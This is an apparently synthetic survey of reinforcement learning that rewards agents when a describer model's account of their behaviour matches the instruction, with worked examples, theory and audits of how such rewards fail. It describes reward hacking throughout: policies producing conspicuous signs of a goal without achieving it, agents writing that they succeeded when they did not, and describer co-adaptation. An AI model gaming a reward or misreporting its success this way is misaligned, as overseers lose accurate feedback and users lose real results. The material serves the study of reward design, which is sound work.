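# Policies that exploit the goal describer rather than achieve the goal

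## How a description of behaviour becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent by trial and error. The agent makes an attempt and receives a numerical score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In the best-known early successes, such as chess and Go, a program could compute the score from the final position. In a more recent family of methods, a model reads the record of the attempt and describes in words what the agent did or seemed to be trying to do. A second step compares that description with the agent's instruction and gives a higher reward for a closer match.

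Such a reward depends on how a model describes the agent's behaviour. An agent that puts a cup in the sink receives the reward, but so does an agent that leaves the cup on the counter if the model still writes "the robot put the cup in the sink".

People accept this risk because most tasks have no program that checks success. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) give the example of building a house in a simulated world. Even with access to every variable in the simulation, it is hard to write code that decides whether a house has been built. A physical robot has only its observations to go on. Words are an obvious substitute, since people already use them to tell each other what they want. In *From Language to Goals*, Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) point out that a fruit-bowl detector could provide the reward for the command "go to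 the fruit bowl" in any house, while the right sequence of steps changes with the floor plan. Office and web tasks are no easier to check. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that must buy the cheapest opaque phone case in a web shop, where somebody has to decide how opaque the case must be. Their web benchmark came with hand-written checking scripts, but they had to repair some of those scripts before they could trust them.

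The policy is the rule or model by which the agent chooses its actions, and training changes it. A trajectory is the record of one attempt, including observations, actions and, where the agent is a language model, often its written reasoning. The commanded goal is the instruction for that attempt. The describer turns the trajectory into words, and the matcher compares those words with the commanded goal and returns the reward. True success means that the agent achieved the goal according to a separate check that does not affect the reward. A false positive is a failed trajectory that receives the reward of a success. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward through behaviour that does not serve the goal the reward is meant to promote. In a training run, it shows up as true success falling while the measured reward keeps rising.

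### One attempt, step by step

Suppose the commanded goal is "put the cup in the sink". During the rollout, the policy uses this sentence and the camera images to choose arm movements. The describer, which is not given the instruction, then generates a one-sentence description of the video. In this example, a crude matcher counts the words that the description and the goal share. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of two fractions: the share of the description's words that occur in the goal, and the share of the goal's words that occur in the description.

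The reward then goes to the training algorithm. A common choice, group relative policy optimisation, runs several attempts at the same goal and turns each reward r into an "advantage", (r − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. A positive advantage makes the actions of that attempt more probable next time, and a negative one makes them less probable. Four invented attempts show what can happen:

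| What happened | Description | Reward (F1) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup in the sink | "put the cup in the sink" | 1.00 | +1.52 |
| Cup in the sink | "set the mug in the basin" | 0.50 | −0.51 |
| Cup next to the sink | "place the cup beside the sink" | 0.67 | +0.17 |
| Cup untouched | "the arm moved over the table" | 0.33 | −1.18 |

The description in every row is correct, but the update discourages one of the two successes and mildly encourages the near miss, because "beside" is one mismatched word while "mug" and "basin" are two. A better matcher would fix this case, but the algorithm would still receive only the third column, and nothing in the update would refer to the cup.

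### Four designs

In the simplest design, the pipeline above, the describer sees only the trajectory and writes a free description, which is then compared with the text of the goal. *Cycle-Consistent Search* (An, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trains web-search agents this way. A frozen describer, whose weights stay fixed while the policy trains, reads the agent's searches and results and tries to reconstruct the user's question. The reward is the cosine similarity between embeddings (numerical representations) of the real and reconstructed questions. If the question asks for the population of the town where an architect was born, and the agent stops after finding the town, the reconstructed question should be too short. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to written answers. A model guesses the instruction from the answer alone,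 and the reward is the F1 score between the guess and the real instruction. Baumli and colleagues cite an earlier case with a game agent, in which Du and colleagues (2023) rewarded steps in the game Crafter by the similarity between a caption and a goal.

In the search study, An and colleagues reason that a good trajectory carries all the information in the question, so training should maximise the mutual information between question Q and trajectory T, H(Q) − H(Q | T). H(Q) does not depend on the policy, so training should make the question as predictable as possible from the trajectory by maximising the expected value of log p(question | trajectory). But an agent can do that by typing the question into the search box. To prevent this, they hide the final answer from the describer and replace names in the search queries with generic tags, so that the reconstruction has to rely on what the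 searches returned.

A second design computes that probability directly and skips the written description. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforced Cross-Modal Matching and Self-Supervised Imitation Learning for Vision-Language Navigation*, built it for an agent that walks through real buildings, reconstructed from images, under instructions averaging 29 words. Their "matching critic" reads the views and turns of a walk and assigns a probability to each word of the instruction. Multiplied together, these give p(instruction | trajectory), the probability that the critic would reproduce the instruction from the walk. The product has to be corrected for length. At one half per word, a ten-word instruction scores about one in a thousand and a 29-word instruction about one in 540 million, for equally good walks. The usual correction is to take the logarithm and divide by the number of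 words n:

(1/n) log p(instruction | trajectory)

The paper says only that it normalises the probability by instruction length. Its published scores, such as 0.53, look like the exponential of the average log-probability per word, which gives a typical probability per word. Taking the exponential doesn't change how trajectories are ranked.

The critic learned from human walks paired with their instructions and was then frozen. The agent also earned reward for getting closer to the target and for stopping within three metres of it, because training on the critic alone was "not stable". Adding the critic to those rewards raised success in unfamiliar buildings from 40.6% to 42.5% but did not improve it in familiar ones. A further experiment relied more on the critic. In unfamiliar buildings, with no target locations available, the agent made ten walks per instruction, kept the one the critic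 scored highest and learned to imitate it. Success rose from 42.5% to 61.3%. This is good evidence that the critic's score is informative, at least for choosing among the walks of a policy that already navigates tolerably well.

The score is a weaker guide to any single walk. One agent climbed the stairs as told, stopped exactly on target and scored 0.53. Another, sent to a laundry room, took the right route but stopped 5.5 metres away and scored 0.54. The comparison is loose because the two instructions differ, but such a result is unsurprising when the score averages over words, since most of the instruction describes the route and only a few words name the place where the walk must end.

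In *TOPReward*, Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) tried the same formula on videos of robot arms, using a general-purpose video model instead of a trained critic. It worked less well than asking the model directly whether the robot had finished. They suspect that seeing an object makes its name more probable. If an apple is on the table, "apple" in "peel the apple" would score well whether or not anyone peels it. Another weakness is that the model scores each word given the words before it, so after "put the cup in the", "sink" is fairly likely even without the video.

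Hindsight relabelling instead uses the describer to replace the commanded goal of a failed attempt with the goal the attempt did achieve. The attempt and its new goal become a training example. In an example from *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a robot told to put a green container in a bowl puts the tape there instead, and the attempt becomes a success at "put the tape in the bowl". The describer receives the trajectory, sometimes with a list of objects, and its sentence becomes the new instruction. *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents* (Sumers, Marino and colleagues, 2023) used a vision-language model, which takes images and text and writes text, to label the last image of each of some 10,000 attempts at lifting household objects. The agent then trained to imitate its own attempts under the new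 labels. Only 54.7% of the labels contained the object's usual name, yet success at lifting a named object rose from 7.1% to 64.4%; perfect labels gave 97.9%. The policy trains directly on the describer's labels, without a matcher, so a wrong label teaches the agent a wrong meaning for the words. A correct label can also differ from the one a user would have chosen, since "lift a banana" and "lift something yellow" fit the same attempt.

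Unlike all of these, a direct judge is a model that receives the commanded goal and the trajectory together and returns a verdict or a score. Chen and colleagues settled on a direct judge, showing the model the video, stating that it completes the task, and using the log-probability of the answer "True" as the reward. Baumli and colleagues get a verdict without generated text by checking whether an image is closer to the commanded goal than to a set of other goals in a shared embedding space. Some systems combine description and judging. In one version of the system in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (2024), one model transcribes screenshots into text, and another reads the text, the actions and the instruction and gives the verdict. Much of the evidence on exploitation comes from direct judges, and it only partly applies to describers because the two receive different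 inputs.

### What hiding the goal buys, and what it costs

A judge that is told the goal starts with a hypothesis about what the behaviour shows. In *D&A*, Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.3 to reward each moment of a video of a robot "unfolding the shirt", when the video actually showed a robot folding one. The model wrote a scoring function that measured how much the pixels changed from frame to frame, so any movement counted as progress. Andrade and colleagues use the term "agreement bias" for judges' general tendency to approve flawed behaviour and write reasoning to justify the approval.

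A describer cannot be biased towards an instruction it never receives. Memmel and colleagues built a system in which a describer narrates the video without seeing the instruction, and an assessor reads only the narration and the instruction. In one trial, the task was to turn on a light bulb. The describer reported that the gripper pressed against the switch but the bulb stayed unlit, and the assessor put final progress at zero. However, the goal can still reach the describer through the trajectory, because a language-model agent tends to restate its instruction in its reasoning. The agent may also claim progress on a step where the software returned an error. For these reasons, *AgentBrew* (2026), a relabelling method for tool-using agents, deletes the agent's reasoning before inferring what it did.

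A describer that has not seen the instruction may leave out details that matter. "The robot moved a book" is accurate but useless if the instruction concerned the book with the orange spine. Memmel and colleagues measured this loss on robot videos by how well the rewards ranked good, mediocre and failed attempts (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none). A single model that saw everything and first spelled out what success would look like scored 0.561. Giving the description task to a describer that had not seen the instruction cut the score to 0.457. The score rose to 0.626 only when the describer also received a list of objects to track, drawn up by a step that had read the instruction. On these figures, hiding the goal completely from the describer does more harm than good, and the version that works reveals a little of it. Some goals, such as exact distances and fine spatial relations, are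 also hard to put into words at all.

Written answers show a similar pattern. Wang, Brahman and colleagues had 13 small language models pick the best of four responses, where guessing gives 25%. Inferring the instruction from each response identified the one that stayed on topic 59.6% of the time, against 27.3% for the best direct-judging method. Its accuracy was only 23.3% on precise constraints in the instruction and 27.2% on mathematics. Direct judging with the same models did even worse, so these results don't support using small models as direct judges. They do suggest that a reconstructed instruction captures what a response is about far better than whether the response is right.

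### Ways to exploit a describer

A policy under training does not need to understand any of this. Its behaviour varies, and whatever behaviour the describer and matcher score highly becomes more frequent.

A policy may discover conspicuous features of the scene or the movement that the describer takes as signs of the goal. It can then produce those features without achieving the goal.

An agent can fool any describer that reads its text by writing that it succeeded without achieving the goal, just as a mechanic can sign "brakes checked" on the service sheet without lifting the car.

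A policy can exploit generous labels without creating a false appearance. When the describer uses a broad word for a range of actions, the policy settles on the one that takes the least effort. If a parent counts ten seconds with a wet toothbrush as "brushed his teeth", the child will learn to do only that.

All of these can happen with a frozen describer. Co-adaptation requires a describer that changes. The policy and describer shift together, so their agreement rises without the agent achieving more of its goals. Similarly, a parent can learn to hand over a cup of water when a toddler says "gah", although the child has learned no word that anyone else would recognise. Some systems deliberately create the conditions for co-adaptation. *Iron* (2026), a training method for agents that operate software, rewards actions by how well the instruction matches an inferred intent, and trains a single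 model both to follow instructions and to infer the intent.

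## Theory: why looking like the goal and reaching it come apart

A describer that states what an agent was trying to do infers a purpose from behaviour, and Bayes' rule gives the standard form of such an inference. Call a possible goal g and the trajectory τ. The observer starts with a prior probability p(g) for each goal and has some model p(τ | g) of how an agent with that goal would behave. After watching, the observer's belief in g is

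q(g | τ) = p(τ | g) p(g) / Σ p(τ | g′) p(g′)

where the sum runs over every goal the observer considers. A reward that grows with q(commanded goal | τ) is an idealised version of the describe-then-compare reward. It pays the policy for producing evidence about its goal.

Suppose a robot is told to put a cup in the sink, which is right beside a dish rack. The camera shows the robot's arm but not where the cup lands. The observer thinks the sink and the rack are equally likely goals. The robot can move straight ahead, or it can swing its arm far out to the sink's side, but the swing takes so long that the attempt ends with the cup still in the gripper.

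| Path | Probability if heading for the sink | Probability if heading for the rack | Belief in "sink" | Cup in the sink? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.67 | Yes |
| Wide swing | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.96 | No |

A robot heading for the sink would rarely swing its arm like that, but a robot heading for the rack would do so even less often. With equal priors, the belief depends only on the ratio of these two probabilities, which is 25 to 1 for the swing and 2 to 1 for the direct path. Training therefore favours the swing even though the cup never arrives, since the formula has no term for arrival.

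A camera pointed into the sink would solve this case. A robot heading for the rack would almost never produce a picture of a cup in the sink, so a real success would push the belief close to 1 and no gesture could do better. The problem arises when the outcome is harder to see than the movement. A more accurate observer doesn't help if it is only more accurate about the command. If the policy swings its arm whenever, and only when, the command is "sink", the swing identifies the command perfectly without giving any evidence about the cup. A describer that learns alongside the policy can pick up any such signal, however arbitrary.

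### Legible robot motion

Roboticists have deliberately used this kind of exaggeration to help people who work next to robots. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. A hand that reaches straight for one of two neighbouring bottles is predictable, but for most of the way it could be going for either. Bending its path away from the other bottle makes the motion more legible.

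Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give the formulas. They assume that the observer expects the robot to keep some cost C low, for instance half the squared speed added up over the movement. The predictability of a path is exp(−C). Once the robot has gone from its start S to a point Q, the observer's belief in goal G is

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) · exp(−C(path so far) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

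where V_G(x) is the lowest possible cost of getting from x to G. The legibility score averages the belief in the real goal over the whole movement, with more weight on the early part.

The cost of the path so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels when the beliefs are scaled to add up to 1, and a wasteful movement is not penalized. Suppose two goals are one unit apart on a line, the start is equally far from both, and the rest of the movement lasts one unit of time, so that V_G is half the squared distance to G. The belief in the real goal is then only 0.62 when the hand is exactly at it, because the other goal is still close, but 0.99 when the hand is four units beyond it.

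Dragan and Srinivasa prove that, in a two-goal case of this kind, the score keeps improving as the path bends further away from the other goal, however high the cost C rises. Their remedy is a "trust region", a ceiling β on C.

They tested the ceiling in an online experiment with 297 usable responses. Viewers watched a dot move towards one of two goals and stopped the video when they knew which one it was. Legibility rose with the ceiling up to β = 40 and then levelled off, with no significant fall even at 320. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of the movement. They were more confident and more often right at 40 than with no exaggeration or the most extreme exaggeration, and at 320 they were more inclined to think the dot was going for neither goal. Exaggeration inside the trust region does help, but the benefit can be modest. An earlier experiment with 432 recruits compared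 one straight and one exaggerated movement for a dot, a robot and a human arm, and found only a small advantage for the exaggerated one.

The formula leaves out the possibility that the agent is going for neither goal, which is what viewers suspected of the dot. Adding that possibility could fix the problem. Suppose the observer in the cup example gives "neither" a prior of 10% and assumes that an agent with some other purpose would take each of the two paths with probability 0.2. The observer's belief in "sink" is then 0.64 for the direct path and 0.52 for the swing, so the path that actually succeeds scores higher. But this result depends on the observer's guess about how an agent with another purpose would behave. If the probability is 0.1 instead of 0.2, the swing scores higher again, by 0.67 to 0.65.

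### Showing and doing

People also exaggerate when they want someone to learn from watching them. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, model the behaviour in three steps:

P_doing(a | s, R) ∝ exp(Q*(s, a) / λ)

P_observing(R | j) ∝ P_doing(j | R) P(R)

P_showing(j | R) ∝ P_observing(R | j)^α

Here R is the reward function, which the demonstrator knows and the observer doesn't. Someone who is doing the task chooses action a in situation s according to Q*, the total reward from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards, and λ sets how random the choice is. The observer sees the whole trajectory j and uses Bayes' rule to infer R. Someone who is showing the task chooses trajectories by how strongly they would lead that observer to R, and α sets how strict the choice is.

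The last line also describes a trained policy. Suppose an algorithm maximises α times the logarithm of an observer's belief, plus a bonus for varied behaviour (a common addition in reinforcement learning). If the agent's actions fully determine the trajectory, the best policy is exactly P_showing. In the cup example, a robot doing the task takes the direct path twelve times as often as the swing. A robot showing the task, with only these two paths available, chooses the swing 59% of the time at α = 1 and 97.5% at α = 10.

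When long trajectories carry almost no penalty, the model of Ho and colleagues also predicts that the agent will loop, returning to the same place to repeat a move that signals its goal.

Two experiments support the model. In one, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goals, either to reach a goal or to show a partner where it was. For two of the goals, approaching from one particular side made it clearer which goal was meant. People showing the goal approached from that side in 1.8 of 3 trials on average, compared with 1.05 for people just trying to reach it. In the other experiment, 58 people crossed a floor where some tile colours were safe and stepping on others lost them points. People showing the task returned to tiles they had already visited 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for people just doing it. Those showing the task won just as many points, and a standard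 algorithm for inferring reward functions learned more accurately from their paths.

### When the display replaces the task

In the tile experiment, the demonstrators still earned points for the task, so they had a reason to finish it. Dragan and Srinivasa impose a stronger constraint by considering only paths that end at the goal, so exaggeration only affects which successful path is chosen. A human partner also benefits from knowing the goal early, but a describer that reads the trajectory after the attempt is over does not.

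Other systems add the observer's belief to the task reward. *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) rewards each agent for its task and adds β times the amount by which its latest action brought the others' beliefs closer to its real goal. Because the bonus depends on changes in belief, an agent gains nothing by letting the belief fall and raising it again if future rewards count as much as present ones. However, *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) reports that a heavier weight on legibility skews an agent's paths further away from regions that would suit other goals. In the cup example, if true success is worth 1, the swing earns more than the direct path once the weight on belief exceeds about 3.4. A pure describer reward gives true success no weight, so any advantage in belief is enough for the swing to earn more.

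In *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025) computed what an agent does when its reward depends on a simulated observer's belief. The agent moves through a maze in which the observer can see only some cells. At each step it receives a penalty that shrinks as the observer becomes surer of the real goal. The agent goes to the visible cell that best suggests its goal, steps out of sight and comes back several times, and only then walks to the goal. Once the observer is nearly certain, another step adds almost no penalty, so the agent gains little by arriving. Lepers and colleagues had trouble computing policies that finish, and added a penalty of 0.01 per move.

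The failure was worse in a related experiment, where the agent earned reward when the observer correctly predicted its next action. Without a penalty for moving, the best policy was to stay out of sight and choose "down" forever. The observer predicted every action correctly but was wrong about which cell the agent was in, and the agent never reached its goal. A small penalty per step fixed this too.

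The penalty works in these mazes because it continues until the agent actually reaches its goal and the attempt ends. The simulation detects when that happens. If a describer decides when the attempt is over, an agent can escape the penalty by appearing to have reached its goal.

Optimising the legibility score for a false goal instead of the real one produces misleading motion, and *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extended the formalism to deception. Including misleading behaviour in a describer's training examples may not be enough for it to recognise such behaviour when a policy trains against it. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) considers a similar problem, since people often act to communicate a goal rather than achieve it. It describes an existing solution, a model that learns from recorded behaviour paired with known rewards, but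 this requires the behaviour in use to come from the same distribution as the training data. A policy that trains against the describer breaks that requirement, because training changes the policy's behaviour.

### Rare successes and false positives

Even a describer that is right about most attempts can reward mainly failures when the policy rarely succeeds. Suppose the policy succeeds in 2% of its attempts, and the describer and matcher reward 90% of the successes and 5% of the failures. In 1,000 attempts there are 20 successes, of which 18 are rewarded, and 980 failures, of which 49 are rewarded. So 49 of the 67 rewarded attempts, or 73%, are failures. To reduce that share to a tenth, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.2%. If the policy succeeded half the time, failures would make up only about one in twenty rewarded attempts, even with a false-positive rate of 5%.

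Under group relative policy optimisation, if one attempt in a group of eight earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the rewarded attempt has an advantage of +2.65 and is strongly reinforced. With these figures, that attempt is a failure in 73% of such groups.

Mistaken rewards need not ruin training. If they fall at random on all kinds of failure, the average reward is 0.05 + 0.85 × (true success rate), so the policy can raise it only by succeeding more often. The false positives then add noise and slow learning down. The danger is a mistake that the policy can trigger repeatedly. Suppose all 49 mistaken rewards come from a single habit, holding the cup above the sink until time runs out, which the describer always takes for success. The policy receives a reward of 1 every time it does this and an average of 0.9 when it really succeeds, so a policy that maximises the reward learns the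 habit.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues show how quickly such a habit grows in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026). In the simplest version of their model, each kind of output has a score that determines how often the policy produces it. The score grows at a rate equal to the output's probability times its advantage, which here is its reward minus the average reward. The rate is 0.049 × 0.933 for the habit and 0.02 × 0.833 for real successes, so the habit's score grows about 2.7 times as fast.

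The same analysis shows that some reward errors do no harm. Mistakenly rewarding an output generally doesn't make it more likely if the reward is below the policy's starting average. An error on outputs the policy almost never produces has little effect for a limited time, so the harm depends partly on how often the untrained policy produces them. Some errors even speed up learning. If near misses are more common than successes at the start, giving them partial credit can keep the policy producing them for a very long time, while a matcher that wrongly gives them no credit lets the policy move on to successes. Shang and colleagues prove these results for a simplified policy with a single input and exact gradients, and their experiments with language models broadly agree.

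### What a correct ranking guarantees

In the cup example the reward puts a failure above a success. Rahman and Wachs, in *Inference-Based Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, treat the absence of such reversals as the central requirement for any reward that a model infers. Their own reward involves no written description. It is the similarity that the model CLIP computes between embeddings of recent camera frames and of the goal sentence. The requirement applies equally to a describer, however. Write R(τ) for the true return of a trajectory (its total reward) and R̂(τ) for the inferred return. For any two trajectories,

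if R̂(τ₁) ≤ R̂(τ₂), then R(τ₁) ≤ R(τ₂).

Under this condition, the inferred return never contradicts the true ranking. A single false positive, where a failure earns as much as a success, violates the condition, with the success as τ₁ and the failure as τ₂.

Rahman and Wachs then state a lemma. Under this condition, any change to the policy that raises the expected inferred return also raises the expected true return. Three trajectories are enough to test it:

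| Trajectory | Inferred return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 1.1 |

Both columns give the same ranking, so the condition holds. A policy that always produces B has an expected inferred return of 1 and an expected true return of 1. A policy that produces A half the time and C half the time has an expected inferred return of 5 and an expected true return of 0.55, so the lemma is false as stated. In their proof sketch, Rahman and Wachs argue that policy gradient methods make trajectories with larger inferred returns more probable and that these trajectories also have larger true returns. But an average also depends on how far apart the returns are. C's inferred return is ten times B's, although C is barely better, so a policy can often produce A and still have a higher expected inferred return than one that always produces B.

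The counterexample could describe a robot that either sets a cup down carefully in a corner of the sink (B) or tosses it, in which case the cup is equally likely to land on the floor (A) or perfectly in the middle of the sink (C). If tossing is the only way to get C, a robot trained on the inferred return settles on tossing.

Even when the policy can choose each trajectory freely, ordinary training can violate the lemma for a while. Suppose the policy starts with probabilities of 10%, 80% and 10% for A, B and C, and follows the exact gradient that REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, estimates from samples. The average inferred return is 1.8, so B is below average. Because B is so common, its score falls faster than A's, and A becomes more frequent. The true return first drops from 0.91, then eventually rises to 1.1 as C takes over.

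Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) had already made a similar comparison in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, between staying in one place and moving to either of two neighbouring places with equal probability. They call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other. If the agent may use any policy, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only when they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. For mixes of A, B and C, the inferred returns would therefore have to be a rescaled copy of the true ones.

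Limiting the set of policies allows more unhackable pairs of rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove that any finite set of policies allows some unhackable pair in which neither reward is constant and the two rank the policies differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition they had missed, which rules out only special cases. One of Skalse and colleagues' examples fits a describer that leaves things out. A robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which are all equally important. If the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, no change in which rooms the robot cleans can raise the reward and leave the house dirtier. If the reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, even though it leaves the house dirtier.

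Rahman and Wachs's condition still guarantees that the trajectory with the highest inferred return also has the highest true return, since a truly better trajectory would create a reversal, which the condition rules out. An agent that can reliably produce any trajectory it chooses, and that trains all the way to the maximum, therefore achieves the highest true return. Similarly, if a system makes ten attempts and keeps the one with the highest inferred return, it keeps the best of the ten.

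A weaker form of the lemma holds when the reward can only be 0 or 1. Such a reward cannot exaggerate gaps, and under the condition a higher expected reward never means a lower expected true return. However, a single false positive breaks the condition.

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove a narrower result in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*. Their condition is the same one in reverse: a truly better action must receive a higher reward. They show that when training penalizes moving away from a reference policy, as is common for language models, the optimal policy under that objective has a higher true return than the reference. This is because the optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each option by a factor that grows with its reward, so it never shifts probability from B to A. If the reference policy produces A, B and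 C equally often, its true return is 0.70, and with a penalty weight of 10 the new policy reaches 0.85. The theorem applies only to the optimal policy and doesn't guarantee that policies reached during training will improve on the reference.

All these results assume that the ranking is correct, which researchers can check only on the trajectories they have. Rahman and Wachs compared inferred and true rankings in simulated control tasks, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. For balancing a pole on a cart, the sentence "keep the pole upright" scored 0.98, and so did a sentence describing a pole that has fallen over and lies flat. They take this as a sign that the condition is easy to meet in simple tasks. A likelier explanation is that an attempt in this task ends when the pole falls. If every frame has a positive similarity to the sentence, longer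 attempts collect more reward whichever sentence is used. A high τ can therefore result from the length of the attempts alone.

For a simulated four-legged robot, the result depended on the source of the trajectories. With the sentence "A four-legged robot walking and balanced", Kendall's τ was −0.39 on random movements and 0.59 on those of a partly trained policy, so the same reward looks harmful on one sample and usable on the other. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns of a similar problem with language models. Developers usually measure a reward's accuracy on standard sets of answers, but training applies the reward only to the current policy's own answers, and the measured accuracy can mislead when the two differ. Neither sample of robot movements included the behaviour of a policy fully trained on the inferred reward. Training searches for trajectories with ever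 higher inferred returns, so a ranking mistake absent from the early samples can still determine what the policy ends up doing.

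## Errors of describers and matchers measured on fixed trajectories

Researchers can test a describer and a matcher before any training begins by running both on recorded attempts with known outcomes and counting the wrong rewards. The count alone doesn't show which step went wrong. In the cup example, if the cup is on the counter but the description reads "in the sink", the describer made the error. If the description correctly reads "beside the sink" and the attempt still earns the reward, the matcher made the error.

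A describer may word the same trajectory τ in several ways, so the expected reward for a goal g is a sum over the possible descriptions d:

E[reward | τ, g] = Σ p(d | τ) · m(d, g)

Here p(d | τ) is the probability that the describer writes d, and m(d, g) is the matcher's score. The rewards alone give an auditor only the sum, which doesn't separate the describer's errors from the matcher's. An auditor who also keeps the descriptions can check whether each one is true of the recording, and then whether the matcher scores the true ones correctly. Some errors can't be clearly assigned to either step. For example, "The robot carried the cup to the sink" is true whether or not the cup ended up in the sink, so a matcher that accepts it for the goal of putting the cup in the sink has only made a reasonable guess.

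### A learned captioner in Crafter

Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, trained agents in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. A language model suggested goals such as "chop tree", a captioner described what the agent had just done, and the agent earned a reward if the caption was similar enough to one of the suggestions. In most of their experiments, a short program wrote the captions from the agent's action, so the wording matched the goals exactly. They then replaced the program with a learned captioner to see how much imperfect captions would hurt performance.

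The image model CLIP converted images of the screen from before and after each action into embeddings. A small trained network combined these with the changes in the agent's inventory and surroundings, and passed the result to GPT-2, an early language model, which wrote the caption. The training data were 847 captions by people and 900 synthetic ones, written from three to eight phrasings for each kind of event. The captions were full sentences, such as "You built a sword out of wood". Because the wording now varied more, the researchers lowered the similarity threshold for a reward to 0.5.

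The audit covered recorded play by an expert agent, with 27 to 100 examples of each achievement, and measured which achievements the captioner and matcher would have rewarded in each example. On average the system missed 11% of real achievements. It missed "chop grass" every time because people had described that action by its result, collecting a sapling. A caption about a sapling is accurate but isn't similar enough to "chop grass", so this is a matcher error.

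The system also rewarded achievements that the agent had not unlocked, often ones that shared a word such as "wood", "stone" or "collect" with the one it had unlocked. For example, chopping a tree usually triggered the reward for "chop grass" as well. An agent with the goal "chop grass" would therefore get no reward for chopping grass but would usually get one for chopping a tree.

Every moment in this audit contained at least one real achievement, so the audit measures how often the system confuses one success with another but not how often a caption presents a failure as a success. The training runs also limited such errors, because the captioner described only actions that had succeeded in the game and each goal earned a reward only once per episode. Over three runs under those conditions, the agents unlocked fewer achievements than with exact captions but still did fairly well.

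### Similarity without the outcome

Many systems skip the written caption and compare an embedding of the video directly with an embedding of the instruction. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) audited two such rewards in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*. One uses only the latest frame, and the other, a variant of the Crafter method, uses changes over several frames. They fine-tuned both on recordings with matching instructions from Crafter, Montezuma's Revenge and Minigrid. In Montezuma's Revenge the player has to fetch a key and escape through a door, and in the Minigrid task the agent has to touch objects in a given order.

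They then altered matching pairs so that the recording would no longer fulfil the instruction. They played recordings backwards, put "do not" in front of instructions, joined two tasks and swapped their order on one side, and cut off part of a joined pair. The similarity scores stayed high for all of these, even though the fine-tuning had included similar altered pairs as negative examples. The charts show only average scores, not the share of altered pairs that would earn a reward. One alteration is also a doubtful test, because a recording of two tasks does fulfil the instruction for one of them.

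Huang and colleagues give two explanations for the high scores. First, "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" share nearly all their words, so their embeddings are close together although the outcomes differ. Second, the embedding of "pick up a tool, then fix a machine" is similar to that of a recording in which the agent only picks up the tool, or does the steps in the wrong order.

The reward scheme makes this worse. At each step the agent receives the current similarity as its reward, and once the total for an instruction reaches 2.0, the system moves on to the next one. Any five steps at a similarity of 0.4 are therefore enough to mark an instruction as done.

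The training results are poor. The score below combines the success rates on all subtasks, and higher is better:

| Reward in addition to the game's own | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Curiosity bonus for new observations | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity, latest frame | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Similarity, several frames | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |

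Similarity rewards made no useful difference in Montezuma's Revenge and did clear harm in the other two games. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents collected reward for falling off cliffs. The Crafter result is weaker evidence about false rewards than it seems, because the agents had to follow a fixed list of instructions that didn't cover zombie attacks, and Huang and colleagues think the list itself held them back.

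A simulated reward isolates the effect better. For *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023) wrote a program that reads the true state of Montezuma's Revenge and rewards the agent only when it completes an instruction, then loosened this rule step by step. With only a curiosity bonus, all agents learned to reach the exit. Adding the exact reward kept success at 100% and sped up learning slightly. Success fell to 73.3% when partial matches also earned a smaller reward, and to 16.7% when the order of the instructions stopped mattering as well. In that last version, the agents kept walking towards the door, as in the final instruction, without having fetched the key. The 2024 paper reports the same figures, so the two papers count as one experiment.

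Completing every instruction was still the best policy under the loosened rewards, but most agents didn't find it in the time available. A reward model that Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn trained on 5,000 annotated clips did just as badly, with a 16.7% success rate.

Huang and colleagues also compared missing rewards with false ones. They removed the correct reward from part of the map, or added a small false reward of 0.1 across an equal part, and the false rewards did more damage. Their proposed repair therefore accepts more misses. It pays once per instruction, and only if the similarity s reaches a threshold q that 90% of true matches reach. It also subtracts f, the share of recent steps on which that instruction passed the threshold:

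reward = max(1[s ≥ q] − f, 0)

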